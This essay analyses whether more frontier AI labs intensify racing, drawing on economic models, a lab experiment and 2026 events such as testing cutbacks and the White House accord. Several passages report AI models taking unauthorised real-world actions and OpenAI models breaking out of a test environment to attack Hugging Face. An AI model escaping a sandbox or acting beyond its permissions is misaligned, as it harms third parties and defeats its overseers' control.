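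More teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then take more precautions than weak ones, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be a weak one that took few precautions. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, where skipping precautions can easily decide the race, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 63%. If µ is 4, so that skill decides most races, a third team lowers it from 4.7% to 3.1%. The effect reverses at a µ of about 2.7, where the risk is around 10%, so at this enmity a third team helps only if the race is already fairly safe.

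This exception gives little support to defenders of a split. Armstrong and colleagues point out that dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if each half forgot how capable the other was. Anthropic's founders had built OpenAI's best model and knew what it could do. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows, and extra teams always add to the danger because they tend to shrink that lead.

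In this model, an extra team also brings its own capability and takes nothing from the other teams, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company.

### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. If N equal firms share a pool of R, each has R/N. If each firm spends v on speed and the rest on safety, the industry spends N × v on speed and R − N × v on safety. In the model, total spending on speed, N × v, grows with the number of firms, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

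A simple contest model shows why firms might shift towards speed when they have more rivals. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If one of two equal firms spends 10% more on speed, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of nearly 5%. If one of four equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 25% to 26.8%, a relative gain of about 7%. The relative gain is larger with more rivals because the firm starts with a smaller share and has more to take from the others.

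The model also has a critical market size. With fewer firms than this, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. With more, it expects to lose, because the race has become so careless, but it races anyway. That sounds irrational, but some arithmetic makes it less strange. Let p be the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, W the value of winning, and D the loss from a catastrophe. A firm that builds AGI can expect

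(1 − p) × W − p × D

If a rival builds AGI with the same chance of catastrophe, the firm's expected payoff is −p × D. With p at 20%, W at 10 and D at 100, building AGI is worth −12 and letting a rival build it is worth −20. The firm does best if nobody builds AGI, but if somebody is going to, it does better by building it itself. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

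The difference between the two values is (1 − p) × W, which doesn't contain D, so the catastrophe doesn't deter the firm, however terrible it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that firms can race as if there were no risk, regardless of how large the catastrophe would be. But the arithmetic assumes that the firm's own decision changes neither p nor whether anyone builds AGI. That is reasonable for the twentieth lab in a field, but much less so for one of three, since the other two might slow down if it left.

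More money always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety also depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, more money can make the outcome safer, because each firm can afford to spend more on safety as well as on speed. In a crowded market, it makes the outcome more dangerous. Amazon's billions could therefore have increased or reduced the danger, depending on how crowded the frontier already was.

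This model also gives some support to the idea that a careful rival can slow the race. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving slowly, the others have less to fear from it and should slow down too. A government project that puts safety first could have the same effect, even though it adds a competitor, and would also offer a safer route to AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that such measures help "in some environments".

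The commitment also has to be convincing. Anthropic's current policy gives a careless rival that is tied with it little reason to relax. Rivals also can't plan around restraint that Anthropic never promised, such as its November 2026 delay.

### A lab with its own chips

The economist Li Gan (2026) assumes the opposite about resources in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own computing power and technology, and the existing labs keep all of theirs.

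The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slower gives the safety researchers more time to learn before the models become really dangerous. Gan calls this benefit the value of a month, V. If V is 1%, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.01.

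The question for each lab is how large V must be before it accepts another month of delay. The answer depends on four other quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting for its money.
- κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win the prize of commercial leadership. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
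- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the prize is worth Π, and each lab's business is worth B whether or not it wins, then π = Π/(Π + N × B).

Now suppose that all the labs are moving at the same speed and one of them considers finishing a month earlier.

1. Its own work accounts for one Nth of the industry's danger, so hurrying adds V/N to the cumulative hazard.
2. It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth r.
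3. Its chance of winning, now 1/N, rises by κ(N − 1)/N². The prize is worth Π, and the lab's total stake is Π/N + B. Multiplying the extra chance by Π and dividing by the stake gives a gain of κ(N − 1)π/N.

The lab stops speeding up when the added danger equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

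If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be just r. The labs would then count all the danger instead of one Nth of it, and they would gain nothing from the contest because none could get ahead.

For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and π at 0.5, which makes the hurdle 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. An extra lab raises both parts, because each lab then counts a smaller fraction of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share π shrinks as labs join, but (N − 1)π still grows.

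| | Prize's share, π | Hurdle (a month) | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.50 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The main figures in this table's three-lab row are scenario inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, taken from their worked example. Gan also assumes that three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, and then picks the κ that makes this true. The other rows show what would follow if that scenario were right, so the table is not a forecast.

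The results depend a good deal on these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the three-lab hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed behaviour. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these aren't conditional on a rapid takeoff.

The jump from 11% to 95% is also much too steep to take literally. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals, so a lab in the model loses nothing by shutting off nearly all its customers. A real lab that did so would soon be unable to pay for its chips. This omission probably exaggerates how strongly labs respond to a new rival, though the direction of the response may well be right.

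### Talent moved or a contender added

People disagree about whether spinouts add competitors or only move talent around, and the two models differ on the same point. If departures only move talent, the industry is dividing a fixed pool, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan's model fits better if a spinout becomes an additional contender with its own computing power.

Anthropic's founding was close to dividing a pool, but the chips it got from Google and Amazon after 2023 made it more like an added lab. Most later spinouts never became like an added lab, so Gan's experiment doesn't describe them.

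Dividing the pool among more labs speeds up progress in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and it can do so in Gan's equations too. Gan doesn't work out this case, but we can. Suppose two labs' chips are shared equally among three, so that each has two-thirds as many as the original two did. In the equations, progress depends only on how much computing a lab puts into research. With three labs competing, each wants to do as much research as in the table's three-lab row, which takes 75% of its smaller supply instead of 50%. The takeoff period therefore still falls from 27.7 months to 18, even though the total number of chips hasn't changed.

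The resources for the extra research come from customers in Gan's model and from safety in the fixed-pool model, and taking them from safety is clearly worse.

But these calculations leave out the loss of know-how and working relationships when a lab splits, which could slow progress for the first year or two.

### Whose mistakes count

More labs make each one hurry more in some models but not in others. Gan's hurdle rises partly because the main version of his model divides the same total danger among the labs, so each of three labs accounts for a third of it and each of four for a quarter. An extra lab therefore adds no danger of its own and is harmful only because it makes everyone race.

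Gan also tries keeping each lab's danger fixed, so that a fourth lab adds as much as each of the other three. A lab's own share of the danger then no longer shrinks as others join. The hurdle becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

which works out at 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. After the third lab, the prize is spread so thinly that each lab has less reason to hurry, and the share of computing power it puts into research can fall. But there is now another lab that could cause a disaster. In the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, this outweighs the greater caution, and the total risk rises with every lab.

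Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, goes further and concludes that two is the worst number of competitors, a result he reached a year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, everybody dies. A lab's own recklessness is therefore just as deadly with ten rivals as with one, but the lab gains less from it, because a slightly better product is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals.

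Let w be the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, as the most reckless player sees it. The temptation to loosen restraints is then proportional to

(N − 1) × w / (N × (N + w))

If w is 0.1, a third player lowers this from 0.024 to 0.022. If w is 10, a third player raises it from 0.42 to 0.51. The effect reverses at w = 1, so a third lab calms the race only if even the most reckless lab fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. That seems to describe anyone who believes the danger is real, although an executive who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction will have a much higher w than one who would merely be disappointed.

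Polborn's model also gives a lab no reason to be stricter than its most reckless rival. Being stricter lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the rival's recklessness alone determines the danger. The lab therefore loosens its restraints to match the rival, and all labs end up equally reckless, whatever their values. In this model, a careful newcomer can reduce the danger only by adding to the number of competitors, as any newcomer would.

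The right assumption depends on the kind of disaster. If the first lab to build a very powerful AI settles the outcome for everyone, only the winner's mistakes matter, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. But each lab adds to the danger if any lab's model might escape and do irreparable harm. This second assumption seems closer to the incidents of 2026, in which models from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world.

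### One lab holding back

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs slows down alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the share that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three labs followed the rule, so one lab acting alone achieves just 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. If the lab cuts its research only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs did the same.

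Whether rivals slow down depends partly on how many there are. Gan finds that, for small cuts, they slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's business, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is worth less. In the scenario, the prize is worth three times the business. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so the rival would slow down. With three, it is three, so the rivals would not change speed. With four, it is eight, so they would speed up if they could. By this reasoning, restraint was more likely to spread when OpenAI had one serious rival than it is now.

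A voluntary promise by all the labs to go slowly wouldn't hold in this model either, because each lab could gain by breaking it. Agreements that limit safety risks but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, don't change the hurdle.

One of Gan's remedies is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for everyone equally, so the labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Anthropic took nearly the opposite view in 2023, when it held back its capabilities research to avoid speeding up the field. Gan's result requires publication to be complete and immediate, and it leaves out foreign rivals who would read the findings. A lab that publishes half of what it knows probably just helps the others catch up.

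The main weakness in Gan's account of restraint is that each lab picks one research share and sticks to it, whereas real labs watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond when a rival stops. At first, further development raises a firm's profits quickly and the danger is small, so both keep going. Later, the danger exceeds the gain. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% but carries a 4% risk of losing everything, a firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

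If each firm can see immediately what the other is doing, they do stop. The first firm to stop knows that its rival will notice. The rival no longer has to worry about being overtaken, so it faces the same choice between a 3% gain and a 4% risk, and stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this case neither firm goes past the point where the danger exceeds the gain. They note that the argument can be extended to more than two firms.

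This result is more hopeful than Gan's, but it requires both visibility and trust. Both firms may race until disaster if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. Better visibility can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, finds that hidden capabilities also make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace, according to Gan.

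Distrust of Altman was one of the main reasons Amodei's group gave for leaving OpenAI, so that split created two labs with less trust in each other than most competitors start with. Each additional lab is also one more that the others must watch and trust. Suppose a lab thinks each of its rivals is 90% likely to stop if the others do. With one rival, it can be 90% confident that everyone will stop, but with three its confidence falls to 73%, which may not be enough for it to stop too.

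A lab may also wait for selfish reasons. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms sometimes delay releasing an AI system so they can learn from a rival's experience with a similar one. But when being first is valuable, they may release too early, especially if their technologies are alike. Spinouts usually start with their parent's methods, so a split may produce the rivals most likely to rush.

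### Falling behind in an experiment

All these models assume that labs calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race, using 172 pairs of participants. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

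Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback. For someone who always chose the unsafe option, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would also affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

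The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it stopped being significant when the researchers left out what each player had done in the first round. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and their opponent had played safely, the estimate was that being ahead made the player slightly more likely to take another risk. The researchers found these patterns only after their original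 predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again in a new experiment.

Still, the copying fits the view that one lab's haste makes others hasty. It fits about equally well with the hope that caution spreads, since players were also more likely to play safely after their opponent had done so. The experiment did not directly test the effect of an additional lab, because every race had exactly two players. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, whereas the danger from AI that worries people most is shared by everyone.

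### What better safety methods would have to achieve

The models mostly leave out differences in how careful labs are and the copying of safety methods, the two things that Anthropic's defenders care about. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same attitude to disaster, and Gan's racing labs are identical. Polborn lets players differ in how much they want to win, but they all end up behaving like the most reckless one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do consider a cautious entrant, but it helps by slowing its rivals, not by teaching them anything. None of the four includes a lab that invents a better safety method and passes it on, which is how the race to the top is supposed to work.

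Gan's figures still allow a rough comparison. In his scenario, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If the third lab also persuaded the other two to join it in doubling safety research from 5% to 10% of their computing power, the risk would fall to 67.5%. All three would have to increase their safety research fivefold, to 25%, to bring the risk down to 53.6%, almost back to where it was with two labs.

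Better methods could achieve this more cheaply than bigger budgets. If the third lab's ideas made everyone's safety research one and a half times as productive, the risk would be 59%, and if they doubled its productivity, 44%. At some point between those two gains, the newcomer would offset the risk from the extra racing. In every case, labs that feel safer race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. When safety research is one and a half times as productive, for example, they put 78% of their computing power into capabilities instead of 50%.

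The comparison assumes that nobody else would have become the third lab, which tilts the result against Anthropic. If another lab would have taken its place, any improvement in safety methods that Anthropic spread would count entirely in its favour.

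## Whether the race grew more intense and what drove it

AI models improved much faster in 2026 than in 2021, but this doesn't show that the labs raced harder. A lab without rivals would also speed up if chips got cheaper or its researchers found a better method. Most of the figures people cite about the race measure progress rather than racing.

### Releases and leads

The time between major releases seems an obvious indicator of how intense the race was. The gaps from one whole version number to the next were roughly as follows.

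| Developer | Models | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, 4, 5 and 6 | 33, 29 and 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 4, 8, 15 and at most 14 |
| Google | Gemini 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 12, 11 and at most 11 |

The gaps between OpenAI's numbered releases shortened, as they might in an intensifying race, but Anthropic's grew longer and Google's barely changed. These gaps are poor evidence for or against a faster race, because each company decides for itself which models get a new version number, and labs also release updates in between. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A lab might release that often because it fears a rival, but also because it wants feedback or would rather not surprise the public with one big jump.

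The gap between the best model and the next lab's best has shrunk. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic took a year to announce a model that beat it. In October 2026, Anthropic's best model was one point ahead of OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index, although Anthropic's next model, in November, scored eight points more than OpenAI's had in October. A small lead gives labs a reason to race, but it isn't evidence that they did.

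### Time for safety testing

Testing time fits the definition of racing more closely, because a lab that cuts its tests short to release sooner is putting less effort into safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its testers only days to evaluate new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days to evaluate the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

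The comparison probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI had other work to finish on GPT-4 during those six months, and automated tests can now do in hours some of what people used to do by hand. But some of those involved in the testing complained that it had become less thorough, so better tools can't fully explain the change. OpenAI says it gives outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards. This access improves the tests, but it doesn't give testers who have only three days any more time.

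In a second case, from 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say they feared the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

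The newspaper's reporters saw the emails, so this is better evidence than anonymous recollections. It shows that a deadline took priority over a safety concern, but not which rival, if any, the deadline was set to get ahead of. Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security thought OpenAI was more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its own systems, but he was judging from outside. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, quotes him and adds that OpenAI has since paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra.

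The pause, the cancelled model and Anthropic's six-week training delay are signs of less racing, but many staff were not reassured. In September, researchers told Huo (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*) that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, reports that employees of both companies were still accusing managers in late November of putting winning ahead of safety.

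Racing therefore probably intensified between 2022 and the summer of 2026, at least at OpenAI, where most of this evidence comes from. The signs have been mixed since September.

### Spending and the length of tasks

Spending on computing power has grown enormously. Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 raised $124 million, while its commitments for computing power now come to roughly $800 billion, more than five times all the money it has raised. But a monopolist with eager customers would also buy a lot of chips. The size of the commitments doesn't show whether a company fears that a rival will get the chips first or is simply confident about its sales.

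The most quoted measure of progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that time horizons grew a little less than fourfold a year from 2019 through 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that they now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

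The trend has held up fairly well under checking. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are off by as much as people typically differ from each other.

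The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Models went through the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain the rapid doubling since then.

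A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would show progress without establishing whether labs were racing. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best in those fields. This suggests that a better training method caused much of the acceleration, and a lab with no rivals could have used it too.

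### Whose plans moved

If the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic drove the race, the two labs should react to each other more than to anyone else. Several of the cases below come from *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Daily Sabah's reprint of the Reuters story about ChatGPT's launch. The others involve Google and the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

| When | What one lab did | How another reacted | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
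| November 2022 | Rumours spread of Anthropic's chatbot | OpenAI built and released ChatGPT in two weeks | Probably the date |
| December 2022 | OpenAI's ChatGPT took off | Google ordered a set of AI products | Plans and dates |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI succeeded with reasoning models | Anthropic moved researchers onto them | Plans |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1 | Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward | Dates |
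| Late 2025 | Anthropic improved Claude Code | OpenAI put more resources into Codex, its own coding tool | Plans |
| December 2025 | Google had just released Gemini 3 | Altman declared a "code red" and put off other projects to improve ChatGPT | Plans, perhaps dates |
| June 2026 | Anthropic filed to go public | OpenAI filed a week later | Possibly the filing date |

Anthropic appears in four of the seven cases, but only one of those four, the ChatGPT case, concerns a model's release date, and the evidence for it is anonymous. The plainest admission of a competitor's influence came from Altman, who wrote on X a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The Wall Street Journal reported his code red memo in December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks of the memo, but training a model takes longer than that, so the memo changed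 the launch date at most.

A lab also doesn't necessarily go faster by moving people to a different product. When Anthropic put researchers onto reasoning models, it had to take them off other work. The effect on the field may still have been considerable, because two labs were then improving a powerful method instead of one.

The share filings show how closely the companies watch each other. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to file first, and Reuters' sources say Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over the rushed timetable. He reportedly told her to work it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. But OpenAI did not follow Anthropic all the way to a stock market listing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it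 was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever either company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow. Some releases would closely follow a rival's by chance. A lab that releases something every ten weeks has a one in five chance of doing so in the two weeks after any given release by a rival.

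### With OpenAI and Google alone

In two of the biggest reactions, ChatGPT alarmed Google in 2022 and Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI three years later. Anthropic may have affected when the first happened, but neither required a third lab. According to The Decoder's summary, the people who described OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 also said the company wanted to keep up with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI. Anthropic isn't on that list. OpenAI sold ChatGPT mainly to consumers and Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, so Google was a bigger threat to ChatGPT than Anthropic was.

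From 2023 to the middle of 2025, OpenAI would have felt most of the documented pressure even if Anthropic had never existed. That changed once Anthropic was winning business customers with Claude Code and its models topped the rankings. In October 2026, OpenAI's best model was seven points ahead of Google's and one behind Anthropic's. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had a comfortable lead and more freedom to slow down, unless the people who built Claude had gone to Google instead.

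So the split explains some of the pressure in late 2022 and much of it since late 2025, but little in between. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic's founding set off a race that has grown steadily since.

### China, money and AI that helps build AI

If competition with China drove the race, American labs would hurry most when Chinese models came close, and the US government would resist any limits. OpenAI's reaction to DeepSeek fits the first prediction, and the government's behaviour fits the second. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an order on reviewing frontier models, even though the reviews would be voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that he said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. He later signed a revised order without a ceremony.

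Pressure from China would exist however many American labs there were. But Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so a lab that feared only them would have had time for more than a few days of testing. Chinese competition better explains why the government doesn't slow the race than why labs rush individual releases.

Investor money should make labs hurry before funding rounds and share sales, and the June filings fit that. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic thought whichever company listed first would influence how investors valued both. They were also fighting over accounting. Anthropic counts the full price its customers pay as revenue, including the part it passes on to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's figures were inflated, partly to cheer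 up employees whom Anthropic's growth had demoralised.

Money and rivalry are hard to separate because investors favour a lab that seems to be winning. Money intensifies rivalry, but it also lets a lab keep going without a close rival. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospect of such a valuation would attract competitors even if nobody had quarrelled at OpenAI in 2020.

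If AI's part in its own development drove the acceleration, models should have improved faster even if rivals made no progress, mainly in the last year or so and mostly on work that a computer can check. The evidence fits this pattern. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the difference. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios.

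This can't explain why labs hurried in 2022, when the models could do little research, and it can't fully explain why they hurry now. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research involves a lot of this kind of judgment, such as deciding which idea to try next.

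But self-improvement gives labs a new reason to race. If research goes twice as fast, a lab that is one month behind lacks what used to be two months of progress, and the leader can use its better model to pull further ahead. Rivalry and self-improvement therefore strengthen each other, so their effects shouldn't be added up as if they were separate causes.

Anthropic's handling of METR's report shows how hard it is to tell racing from caution. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A lab would do that whether it was protecting its lead or trying to slow the field down.

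### Cooperation in September 2026

Competing labs can also work together. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. Amodei had published his call for pacing only days earlier, so the cooperation began before that call.

How far AI labs can cooperate depends partly on antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that some legal experts think a coordinated pause would break that law. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or issue waivers. Lehane didn't expect to need a waiver and pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information. Both could be right, because telling a rival about a dangerous fault is very different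 from agreeing with a rival on how fast to build.

Other people suspected a scheme against smaller companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that alarm bells go off when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, a former Google researcher who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Gomez has an interest in criticizing the plan, because he competes with these labs and would have to follow their rules. But large labs can afford inspections and paperwork more easily than small ones.

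On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

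1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they misbehave, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding". None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Basu sums up the message as "press ahead" and "police yourselves", and notes that OpenAI launched many products the same day. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

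The accord could still discourage labs from racing by skimping on safety. A lab loses less by paying for audits if its rivals have to pay for them too. But the accord does nothing about speed, and speed can undermine the audits. An outside evaluator can't check much in a few days, and the four layers don't guarantee more time than that.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the administration opposed a slowdown because China would not pause. Axios quoted him as saying, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters". Trump took a similar line after the accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down the idea despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

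Bessent's argument is strongest against a long pause by America alone. If Chinese labs are about seven months behind, American labs could spend two extra months on safety and still be ahead. The argument doesn't count against a joint slowdown unless China would refuse or cheat. A government can't find out whether China would do so if it won't discuss the matter. Staying ahead also isn't all that matters, because if an AI system escaped human control, it would make little difference which country had built it.

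### Whether more labs make agreement harder

An agreement to slow down has to include every lab that could take the lead. If each lab must trust each of the others, the number of relationships rises from one with two labs to three with three labs and 15 with six. An agreement between OpenAI and Google could have covered most of the frontier for much of this period if Anthropic hadn't existed. But an agreement between only those two companies would have looked even more like a cartel to Ferguson and Gomez. The accord doesn't address speed, but a more likely reason than the number of labs is that Trump had made it clear he didn't want anything to slow America down.

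A lab founded over safety concerns might make an agreement easier to reach, because it wants one. Anthropic has pushed harder for regulation than any other lab, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. It also joined the employees from several labs who petitioned the government in July for tools to "deliberately pace" development.

The same article describes Anthropic as having few allies. It was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's Huang, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a fight over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This unpopularity could hurt its proposal for a speed limit, because officials who already distrust the company may see the proposal as one more attempt to get its way.

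The old quarrel doesn't help explain the race either. At a summit in India in February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked the executives on stage to join hands, and Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, refused. Yet in September Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down, and Brockman, whom Amodei had refused to work with in 2020, signed the same accord as Amodei. The attack on Hugging Face had frightened people at both companies. That fear probably did more to bring them together than any change in how they felt about each other.

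The call for restraint also may not have needed a separate company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against continuing at full speed several days before Amodei published his essay. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, Pachocki would have had more allies there, though Amodei would not have had his own training run to delay.
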